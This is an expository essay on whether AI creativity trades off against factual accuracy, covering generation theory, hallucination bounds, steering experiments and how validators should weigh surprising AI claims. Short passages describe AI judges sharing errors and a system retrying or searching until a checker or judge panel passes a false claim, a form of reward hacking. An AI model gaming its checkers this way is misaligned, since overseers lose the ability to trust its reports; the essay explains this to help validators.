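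Deadlines also bring the tradeoff back. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) orders strings by preference, for example with simpler proofs first, and counts the i-th string in K only if the algorithm produces it by step D(i). For some families of languages, any algorithm that eventually stops making mistakes has a timely density of zero, however late the deadlines are. These families contain a chain of growing languages, each earlier one very sparse within the final one. The adversary can make K look like one of the sparse languages for as long as it likes, and an algorithm that must stop making mistakes has to stay inside that language while the deadlines for the rest of K pass.

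If the algorithm may keep making mistakes at a rate that shrinks to zero, it can again reach a density of 1/2, as long as D(i) grows faster than linearly. But the error rate can't shrink too quickly. With D(i) = i², it can't shrink faster than about 1/√t after t steps, or roughly 100 mistakes in the first 10,000 steps. A validator who wants good ideas reasonably soon, not just eventually, may therefore have to accept occasional bad ones.

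Tolerating more errors does not always allow more breadth. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the algorithm keep making errors forever at a limited rate. For numbered lists without deadlines, this does not improve the guaranteed density, because 1/2 is already available. For families too large to number, they show that some are manageable only at or above a certain error rate. But they also construct families in which breadth has a fixed ceiling whatever the error rate, and they leave open the question of when more errors allow more breadth.

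### Why a base model makes errors

The game doesn't predict how often an actual language model will be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate for base models. A base model is a language model that has learned to match the statistics of a large body of text, a stage called pretraining, but has had no further training.

They divide plausible strings into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They then define a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half the strings come from the training distribution and half are random errors, and the task is to tell them apart. One can turn any language model into a test-taker by counting a string as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The bound is

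generation error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. If the model misclassifies 10% of the test strings and δ is 0.01, at least 18% of its outputs are errors.

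The proof covers the two ways to fail the test. If the model accepts an error as valid, it has given that error a substantial probability and will sometimes generate it. If the model rejects a valid string, it has given that string too little probability, and a well-calibrated model must put the missing probability on other low-probability strings. The valid strings among those can hold at most |V|/|E| of the probability in total, so the rest falls on errors. The factor of 2 appears because each type of string makes up half the test.

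Birthdays are a useful example because they follow no pattern that a model could learn. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. The model could memorise all of these, but by Alan Turing's estimate, the share of one-off observations in a sample is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. A model that imitates the distribution of such statements will therefore state a birthday it has never seen about 20% of the time, and that birthday will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

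The exact theorem, which holds with 99% probability, also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is therefore about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion.

Calibration here concerns the probabilities the model gives to strings, not the confidence it expresses to a user. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all strings above the 1/|E| threshold and how often those strings occur in the training distribution. If the two differ, scaling the probabilities of those strings up or down would improve the model's fit to the text. Ordinary pretraining therefore pushes δ towards zero, and the model imitates the whole distribution, including statements of facts it has no way to learn.

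A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which the bound permits because the model is so badly calibrated. If this answer makes up 2% of the training distribution and 100% of the model's outputs, the miscalibration term δ is 0.98, which cancels the rest of the bound. Such a model also has almost no breadth. A better model can avoid errors by answering only what it can find in a database or work out with a calculator, and declining otherwise. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They attribute the hallucinations that persist after further training to tests that reward guessing.

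### Systems that test their own outputs

These limits apply even to systems that can reason and use tools. The game allows unlimited computation, and the theorem on consistency and breadth covers models with code interpreters. The generator lacks information about which strings outside its sample are valid. More reasoning or better tools can supply this information only if they help test an output against whatever makes it valid.

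Suppose the generator could use a perfect checker to test whether any given string was in K. It could go through all possible strings in order and output the ones that passed. It would never make a mistake, and it would eventually produce every string in K that the adversary didn't reveal first. After 12, 24 and 36, it could check whether 8 was in K. The remaining problem would be the amount of computation, since it might have to test an enormous number of candidates for each one that passed.

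The minimum error rate for base models doesn't apply to such a system either. Filtering a base model's outputs through a checker changes their probabilities, so the combined system needn't match the distribution of its training text. A system that submits its proofs to a proof checker can therefore try unusual proofs and still be reliable, if it has the resources for the failed attempts.

But the checker has to be accurate. If it accepts some invalid strings, the output will contain errors again, and if it rejects valid strings because they are unfamiliar, valid strings will again be missing from the output. Without a checker, a generator that has only examples of past good work to learn from is much closer to the position of the algorithm in the game.

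## Experiments on creativity and factual accuracy in language models

Researchers have tried to measure how much accuracy an actual language model loses for a given amount of novelty, which the theorems don't determine. They have made a model's choice of words more random, altered its internal workings, and tested how methods that reduce errors affect its creativity. Most of the tradeoffs they found are modest, and most come from small models writing stories or answering quiz questions.

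### Sampling temperature

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token according to the probabilities it has computed. Its temperature setting controls how strongly it favours the most likely tokens. At zero it always picks the most likely token, at 1 it uses the computed probabilities unchanged, and above 1 it picks unlikely tokens more often than it would at 1.

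In *Shakespearean Sparks* (2025), creativity and hallucination rose roughly in proportion as temperature increased. Other experiments found a range in which variety increases with almost no increase in errors. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on designing molecules under a chemical constraint at temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. Diversity rose across this range, while the share of valid molecules held steady or improved slightly up to about 1.0 and fell only at 1.25 and 1.5.

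Changing a model's temperature often barely affects its accuracy on questions with known answers. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports 2024 results from Renze and Guven, who found no significant change in problem-solving accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1.6. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on answering from a supplied text. As temperature rose from 0 to 1, most models' scores changed by at most about 0.02, but Falcon-7B's fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

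Lowering the temperature removes some good ideas along with the bad ones. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) separates defective hallucinations from "intelligent" ones, which are unfounded but useful. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 cut GPT-4o mini's defective hallucinations from 5.0% to 4.5%, the largest change in defective hallucinations for any model tested. It also cut DeepSeek-V3's intelligent ones from 13.4% to 12.4%. So a validator can't gain much reliability this way unless the temperature was very high to begin with.

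Factual errors don't always make a text less useful. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), a model wrote descriptions of molecules to help with a drug-discovery task. The descriptions became less factual as the sampling temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9, but performance on the task varied by less than 3% and stayed above both baselines at every setting.

### Disabling the components behind creative writing

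Raising the temperature makes every token choice more random, so it can't show whether creativity and hallucination have a common source inside the model. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) looked for a common source in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, open models with about 8 and 7 billion parameters. Their main experiment had four steps.

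1. They scored each model on two story-writing tests. In one, it writes up to five sentences using three given words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", without the obvious plot. The score, called surprise, measures how far the meaning shifts from each sentence to the next. In the other, the model revises a story to meet between 7 and 39 constraints, and GPT-4 judges the result.
2. They disabled one component at a time by replacing its output with its average output, so that it no longer responded to the particular text. A component was either an attention head, which moves information between words, or a quarter of one of the processing blocks that follow the heads.
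3. They ranked the components by how much creativity fell without them, and kept the top ten for each model.
4. They disabled each of the ten while the model answered 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia test, and 2,000 from Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. For comparison, they did the same with 200 components picked at random.

Disabling several of the top ten components raised accuracy on both question sets far more than disabling random components did. For example, when asked to name the disorder in which people suddenly fall asleep, Llama correctly answered "narcolepsy" instead of "cataplexy" once one attention head was disabled. The models' general command of language hardly changed. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 6.395 to 6.414 in Llama and from 6.501 to 6.512 in Qwen.

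This is better evidence than a correlation, but it has weaknesses. Of the ten components, Glazer and colleagues report only those that beat the random ones, so the result shows that some components contribute to both behaviours, not that creative components generally do. The scoring also required an exact match with a reference answer. When asked what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of, Qwen answered "clothing", which is true but was counted as wrong. With a component disabled, it answered "skirt". Some of the gain may therefore come from giving the expected kind of answer rather than from better factual recall. Random components are also a weak comparison, because most of them probably do little. A fairer comparison would use components that matter just as much for some other ability, such as arithmetic.

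In a second experiment, Glazer and colleagues steered the models. They had each model write from 50 pairs of prompts, with each pair asking for an unconventional story and a straightforward one, and computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of story. They then added a multiple of that difference to the model's internal activity as it ran. Positive multiples push the model towards creative writing, and negative ones push it away.

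| Steering | Llama: TriviaQA accuracy | Llama: story surprise | Qwen: TriviaQA accuracy | Qwen: story surprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

The top and bottom rows show a clear tradeoff in both models, but the amount of surprise gained per point of accuracy lost varies widely. Steering Qwen from 0 to +2 lowered its accuracy by 11 points and made its stories only about 5% more surprising. At +1 it was less accurate and no more surprising. That looks more like damage to the model than a tradeoff, but damage wouldn't explain the upper half of the table, where steering away from creativity made both models answer more questions correctly.

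Glazer and colleagues also computed a direction that separates a model's wrong trivia answers from its right ones, and compared it with the creativity direction. The cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. As a control, they compared the creativity direction with one that separates positive from negative film reviews. That similarity was −0.07 in Llama, as expected, but −0.46 in Qwen. Since supposedly unrelated directions can be quite strongly related in Qwen, the 0.74 is less impressive.

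### Methods that reduce hallucinations

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) found that methods for reducing hallucinations do not always make a language model less creative, although they had largely expected this. They tested three methods on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and measured both divergent creativity, the ability to produce varied or unusual ideas, and convergent creativity, the ability to produce ideas that work.

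On 199 programming problems, the convergent score was the share of programs that passed all the tests without using forbidden techniques. The divergent score was the share of a program's techniques that didn't appear in any of about 30 human solutions to the same problem. On a story test, the convergent score combined coherence with the number of constraints met, and the divergent score measured the variety of word sequences.

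| Method | How it works | Divergent creativity | Convergent creativity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of Verification | The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft | Up for most models, by as much as 12.5% on programs and by about 2–8% on stories | No consistent change |
| Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) | Subtracts the word predictions of an early layer from those of the last layer | Down slightly, mostly by 0.5–2.5% on programs and by about 2–8% on stories | No consistent change |
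| Retrieval | Adds related documents to the prompt | Between −5% and +3% on programs, with no clear pattern (not tested on stories) | No consistent change |

The effect on creativity therefore depends on the method. Chain of Verification is the most relevant here because it is a form of checking, and it made most models' answers more varied. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that questioning a draft leads the model to consider alternatives, though they didn't test this. They also found that strengthening the five layers most associated with creativity and suppressing the five least associated with it could raise divergent creativity without lowering convergent creativity.

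The study didn't measure how much each method reduced hallucinations on these tasks, so it can't show how much creativity is lost for each error avoided. Its divergent score for programs also counts unusual techniques in programs that fail, so it includes novelty that isn't useful.

### Original ideas that look useless

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, asked six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a brick or a fork, and had people rate the answers. Among the unaltered models' answers, utility correlated negatively with originality (r = −0.49) and more strongly so with surprise (r = −0.64).

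Squaring these correlations shows that originality accounts for about 24% of the variation in the utility ratings, and surprise for about 41%. Many suggestions could therefore be both original and useful. The raters also judged utility only by reading the ideas, and nobody tried them out. A low rating might mean that an idea is useless, or that its use is hard to see, as with the air conditioner sketch shown to someone in the eleventh century. In the second case, the tradeoff exists partly because the validator rejects good ideas for being unfamiliar.

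Schapiro and colleagues also made the models more creative by strengthening the weights (a model's adjustable numbers) that mattered most for prompts like "Surprise me" but not for ones like "Be precise". In a study with 720 raters, the altered models' ideas were more original and surprising on average, but less useful. A combined measure of originality, surprise and utility rose by 15%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, so the method may only have traded usefulness for originality and surprise.

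The altered models also lost 3.13 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The team tried to prevent this by not changing weights that mattered for MMLU questions, but accuracy fell by another 0.71 points. They take this as evidence that the same weights are used for both creativity and factual knowledge, but accept that the result may be due to how they ranked the weights.

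Human writing suggests that the tradeoff isn't inherent in language. In Saakyan and colleagues' study of fiction, the professional writers also judged whether each expression made sense in its context. The odds that it did fell by about 38% with each standard deviation increase in rarity in text from the open model OLMo-2, but rarity made no detectable difference in human text.

### Training that narrows the range of answers

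After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on judgements of which answers people prefer, and this often makes its answers more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites work showing that such training reduces variety among answers to one question and across different questions, and that raising the temperature afterwards can't restore it. Schapiro and colleagues saw the resulting sameness when they asked their six models for unrelated nouns. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up a quarter of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common words in all three model families.

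*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this loss of variety follows from training a model to maximise its expected reward. Suppose two good answers earn rewards of 1.00 and 0.99. Giving the second answer lowers the model's average reward, so the best strategy is never to give it. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which preserves some variety but doesn't remove the incentive to favour the highest-scoring answer.

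A validator who checks answers one at a time won't notice that a model's range of answers is shrinking, since each answer may be excellent. Seeing this requires comparing many answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the same point about training metrics, which can keep improving while the range shrinks.

Losing output diversity matters most when answers are easy to check. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites work in which fine-tuning on example answers raised the share of problems a model solved at the first attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in many attempts. A validator with a good checker can test many answers and needs only one to be correct, so the more varied model, without this fine-tuning, may serve them better. The fine-tuned model should be preferred if the validator can check only one answer.

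But some of the lost variety was probably worthless. The same paper cites a finding that the high-quality outputs of preference-trained models are more varied than those of other models. Variety among high-quality outputs is closer to breadth as defined for the theorems. Fine-tuning also doesn't always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can also end up more varied than the text they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

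### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

None of these tests involves discovery, but *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) came closer to testing it. The study recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Reviewers who didn't know where each idea came from rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas and slightly less feasible.

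In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested whether the ratings predicted how the ideas would score once carried out. They randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, each of whom spent more than 100 hours carrying one out, and had reviewers score the finished projects. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, which closed the original gap. A validator who had picked ideas for their apparent novelty would have overrated the AI ideas. Those ideas came from a 2024 model, so the result may not hold for current ones.

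Epoch AI, a research group, has tested newer models on its own work. In October 2026, it tried six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

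A model can reuse old ideas without stating anything false, so this failure is different from hallucination. Current systems can also do more than reuse old ideas, since AI proved long-open mathematical conjectures in the same year. Epoch's test is small and covers one organisation's work, so it mainly shows that success in one kind of research doesn't guarantee originality in another.

### From small models to capable ones

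Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim that whatever lets a model be creative necessarily increases its risk of hallucination. They prove that for any list of models that a computer could generate, there is some set of correct answers on which every model makes mistakes. But the proof constructs those answers to contradict each model in turn, and does not involve creativity. To link hallucination to creativity, they rely on the effects of temperature, which are much less uniform than the claim requires.

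The experiments don't support such a general conclusion either. Unlike a surprising story, which contains invented events by design, a surprising theorem has to be true. Recalling a fact, such as who won a skeleton race in 2010, also has little to do with noticing a flaw in one's own argument. Glazer and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same tradeoff applies to scientific ideas or to larger models.

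One model could be both more creative and more accurate than another, even if each model has to trade some accuracy for novelty. Similarly, a student makes more mistakes when rushing through an exam, but a better student can be both faster and more accurate. The formula that Mohsin and colleagues give for the tradeoff allows for this because it includes a term for the model's total capacity.

There is little direct evidence that this is happening. In *Shakespearean Sparks*, the stronger models were more creative and also hallucinated more, but the most creative of them was Llama 2 13B, which is now very old. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick described his early use of a current model. He found it creative and thought its weaknesses were no longer simple errors or hallucinations, but this is one user's impression. Saakyan and colleagues included two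 stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, in a small follow-up. Rarer expressions again seemed to fit their context less well, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. The odds that writers judged one of these models' expressions creative were about half those for human text.

A better test would vary the temperature or steering within each of several generations of one model family, on tasks where someone can establish which outputs are correct and new. This would give each model a curve of correct novel results against errors. If newer models produce more correct novel results at the same error rate, novelty and accuracy are improving together, and the slope of the newest curve shows how many errors still come with extra novelty. If newer models only move further along the same curve, more novelty will keep bringing more errors.

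Repeating Glazer and colleagues' experiment on a frontier model would help show whether the shared components matter for discovery. If disabling them improved trivia scores and made stories duller but didn't change the number of correct new proofs, the tradeoff would be about writing style. Developers could then perhaps remove it by training models to keep storytelling and factual work separate, as Glazer and colleagues suggest. If the number of correct new proofs also fell, validators would have reason to worry that making a model safer in this way also removed some of its best ideas.

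## How much evidence a surprising conclusion needs

A validator who receives a surprising claim has to estimate how likely it is to be true and then, as a separate step, decide what to do about it. A check may be worthwhile even if the claim is probably false, or necessary because the claim is probably true but too risky to accept without one.

### Prior odds and evidence

Bayes' theorem is easiest to use here in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The rule is

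odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a true claim passes the check, divided by the chance that a false claim does. A checker that passes 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 claims, of which 1% are true, and a checker gives the right verdict on 95% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones. On average, it accepts 9.5 of the 10 true claims and 49.5 of the 990 false ones. Only 16% of the claims it accepts are true, because false claims far outnumber true ones in what the system produces.

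If half of the claims had been true, 95% of those accepted would be right. A surprising claim therefore needs more evidence than an expected one. Under Bayes' rule, a claim that starts at 50% needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to reach 95% confidence, while a claim that starts at 1% needs 1,881.

Rejecting more false claims helps far more than accepting more true ones. Accepting all ten true claims would alone raise the share of accepted claims that are right from 16% to only 17%. Reducing the share of false claims the checker accepts from 5% to 0.5% would alone raise it to 66%.

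The same reasoning applies to human referees. Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication*, point out that the usefulness of peer review depends partly on what share of submissions deserve publication and what share the journal accepts, so referees' ratings that predict a paper's later citations well don't by themselves show that peer review is useful.

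### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second check with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 19 again, if it is independent of the first. The odds become 361/99, so about 78% of the claims that pass both checks are right. A third independent check would raise this to almost 99%, but the three checks together would reject about 14% of the true claims.

Two checkers are independent if a false claim that fooled the first is no more likely than any other false claim to fool the second. If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it passes the same 59 claims, and the share that is right stays at 16%. Partial overlap also greatly weakens the second check. If the second checker passes half of the false claims that fooled the first, instead of 5%, only about 27% of the claims that pass both checks are right.

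AI checkers often share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

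Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. But Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it shared with them, and underrated more accurate models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A validator who uses a weaker AI system to check a stronger one should therefore expect the weaker system to reject some of the stronger one's best answers.

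Using a panel of AI judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges make mistakes with an average correlation of φ, a standard formula says that they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. On the main dataset the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

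When all nine model judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. On 5.1% of the items, every judge was wrong. The panel did about as well as its best member on one dataset and worse on two others. Kohli counted an answer as right if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, so in some cases the judges may have shared a reasonable minority view.

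Choosing a different kind of AI judge may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of AI judge, though its data couldn't establish why. A validator can also look for contradictions among the judges' answers, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that a shared error leaves no contradiction to find if the judges are consistent about it. After one AI model has approved a claim, a validator will usually learn more from an experiment than from a second model's opinion. (Assessments of an AI system's safety have the same problem when several pieces of evidence depend on one assumption.)

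### Trying until something passes

So far each claim has had one chance to pass, but an AI system can easily try again. Suppose it argues for a false claim in 50 different ways, and the checker has an independent 5% chance of accepting each argument. The chance that the checker accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

A true claim would almost certainly pass at least once too, so the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 1.08. A validator who hears only that some version passed should raise the claim's probability from 1% to about 1.1%.

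The validator doesn't see the failed attempts. With the full record, the validator could easily tell a true claim from a false one, because the true claim would pass about 47 or 48 times out of 50 and the false one about 2 or 3 times. Without the record, the validator could use a stricter check. To keep the overall chance of accepting the false claim at 5%, the check would have to pass that claim on only about 0.1% of individual attempts.

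If the checker always gives the same verdict on a claim regardless of wording, rewording a rejected claim won't help. The system could still submit 50 different false claims, and if the checker's verdicts on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is again about 92%.

This kind of selection can happen without any intent to deceive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve, an AI system that generates many candidate programs, keeps the ones with the highest scores and develops new candidates from them. This produces good programs if the score measures exactly what the user wants, but if the score is only an estimate, the method also favours candidates whose scores are too high. Google DeepMind therefore treats AlphaEvolve's best-scoring materials as leads, which someone still has to make and measure.

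Averaging several judges' scores reduces the effect of mistakes that only one judge makes. But as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, averaging alone can't correct errors that all the judges share. A long search for candidates that the panel scores highly is therefore likely to end up with ones that exploit those errors.

### Accept, inspect or reject

Once the validator has a probability, p, that a claim is true, the decision also depends on what is at stake. Suppose that accepting a true claim brings a benefit B, accepting a false one brings a loss L, and rejecting any claim brings neither. The validator can also pay c for a perfect inspection and then accept the claim only if it is true. The average payoffs are:

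- reject unread: 0
- accept unread: pB − (1 − p)L
- inspect: pB − c

Inspecting is better than rejecting when c is less than pB, the average benefit lost by rejecting. Inspecting is better than accepting unread when c is less than (1 − p)L, the average loss from false claims. The validator should inspect when both conditions hold.

With B = 100, L = 400 and c = 10, the validator should reject claims below 10% unread, accept claims above 97.5% unread, and inspect everything in between. The limits change with the cost of inspection:

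| Cost of inspection | Reject unread below | Accept unread above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 99.75% |
| 10 | 10% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 80 or more | 80% | 80% |

Cheaper checking therefore lets a validator consider more surprising ideas. A claim with a 2% chance of being true isn't worth inspecting at a cost of 10, but it is at a cost of 1. When inspection costs 80 or more, it is never worth paying for, and the validator has to accept or reject on the existing evidence. (A model that can decline to answer faces a similar choice about its own guesses.)

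The lower limit depends on the possible benefit of a claim, but not on the possible loss. If inspection is safe and reliable, the danger of accepting a false claim is a reason to inspect it first, not a reason to skip inspection. If a true claim were worth 1,000 instead of 100, an inspection costing 10 would be worthwhile for any claim with more than a 1% chance of being true.

A cheap check can make an expensive one worthwhile, even if the cheap check is unreliable. In the earlier example, inspecting all 1,000 claims would cost 10,000 and bring in only 1,000, because just ten are true. If the checker screens them first, the validator inspects only the 59 that pass. Most of those are still false, but inspecting them costs 590 and brings in 950 on average, so the screening is worthwhile if it costs less than 360.

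The rule assumes the validator can check any number of claims. A laboratory that can run only 20 experiments a year may have 200 ideas above the lower limit, so testing one means giving up another. It will drop the least likely ideas first, unless they promise an unusually large benefit.

### Whether human reviewers penalise novelty

Under this rule, a validator can give a novel claim a lower probability if such claims are less often true, but shouldn't lower it further just because the claim is unfamiliar. It is hard to tell from a low score which of these reasons the reviewer had.

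Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals out of 150, without knowing who had written them. Moderately novel proposals scored better than the least novel ones, but highly novel proposals scored worse. The researchers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws.

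Boudreau and colleagues think the pattern fits a bias against unfamiliar ideas, but they can't rule out that highly novel proposals have worse prospects. Nobody knew the proposals' true quality, which can be hard to judge even after the research is done. Other funders show a similar pattern. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites evidence that the European Research Council's selection process penalises high-risk research, and that scientists with more novel work got lower ratings in a Swiss funding programme.

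Journals seem to behave differently. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, analysed about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and after adjusting for other manuscript features, the rate for the most novel fifth was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth.

One possible reason is that grant reviewers have to judge an idea mostly on its prior odds, while journal reviewers also see results, which can overcome low prior odds. Teplitskiy and colleagues mention a similar theory by Gross and Bergstrom, in which novel ideas can do well if their authors have results that persuade suitably sceptical reviewers.

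The two findings may also differ because of how the researchers measured novelty. Teplitskiy and colleagues counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that papers rarely cite together. A paper can do this and still reach an unsurprising conclusion. Journals also preferred familiar combinations overall: the most conventional fifth of manuscripts had an acceptance rate 19.9 points higher than the least conventional fifth. (A paper can score high on both measures if most of its references are a familiar mix and a few are unusual.)

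### When the expert's answer is wrong

A validator can wrongly reject a correct answer even with an expert's answer to compare it to. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems whose answers are easy to check but hard to guess. Most of the problems extend a known result with known methods, and an expert in the right specialty could typically solve one in about a day or less. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each.

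Astra's score was lower at first because several more of its answers didn't match the experts' solutions. When the team took these cases back to the experts, the experts found subtle mistakes in their own work. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

When an expert and a model disagree, who is more likely to be right depends on how reliable each is. Suppose that an expert's solution is right 95% of the time (an illustrative figure) and that the expert and the model make mistakes independently. If the model is right 98% of the time, as Astra was, it will be right in about 71% of their disagreements. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, solved 54% of the problems. A model with that record would be right in under 6% of its disagreements with the expert. A validator who automatically sided with the expert would therefore usually be right when the weaker model disagreed,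 but would be wrong in most disagreements with Astra.

Re-examining only the disagreements also misses mistakes that the expert and the model share. Such mistakes are a real possibility here, because some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems.

These disagreements were fairly easy to resolve because each problem had a definite answer and someone who knew how to recalculate it. A referee who rejects a surprising paper, however, may never find out that it was right. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe a famous case in which *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction as "too removed from reality". The weak interaction is now recognised as one of the fundamental forces.

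### The cost of checking

AI has made ideas much easier to produce, but in many fields testing them has not become easier to the same extent. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

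Checking AI outputs also uses up some of the time saved. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. These figures come from a survey of people recruited through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users.

A growing backlog of hypotheses may contain good ideas that nobody would have had before, or it may be mostly junk. Codreanu acknowledged in an interview for Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. That is reasonable if testing is the bottleneck, since a safe project is less likely to waste an experiment, but it discourages useful novelty.

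Scientists seem to check some outputs more than others. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of requests, and did so more often when a request required more expertise. This roughly follows the rule if AI is more likely to be wrong on such requests. But some of these follow-ups weren't checks, and the messages don't show any checking done elsewhere.

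Easy generation can also make claims harder to judge by changing the prior odds that they are true. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the work needed to produce a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter, which AI has weakened without making papers correspondingly easier to check. Suppose that 30% of the papers sent to a journal used to be sound and that easily generated submissions reduce this to 3%. If the referee is as accurate as the checker above in both cases, the share of accepted papers that are sound would fall from 89% to 37%.

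Ma proposes making papers easier to check by having authors submit a "blueprint" with each one, a map that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Readers could then check one part of the argument without reconstructing all of it. Preparing a blueprint takes work, but the author does it only once and every later reader benefits. The idea seems plausible, though Ma offers only a prototype, and an AI system could presumably produce a neat blueprint for a bad paper.

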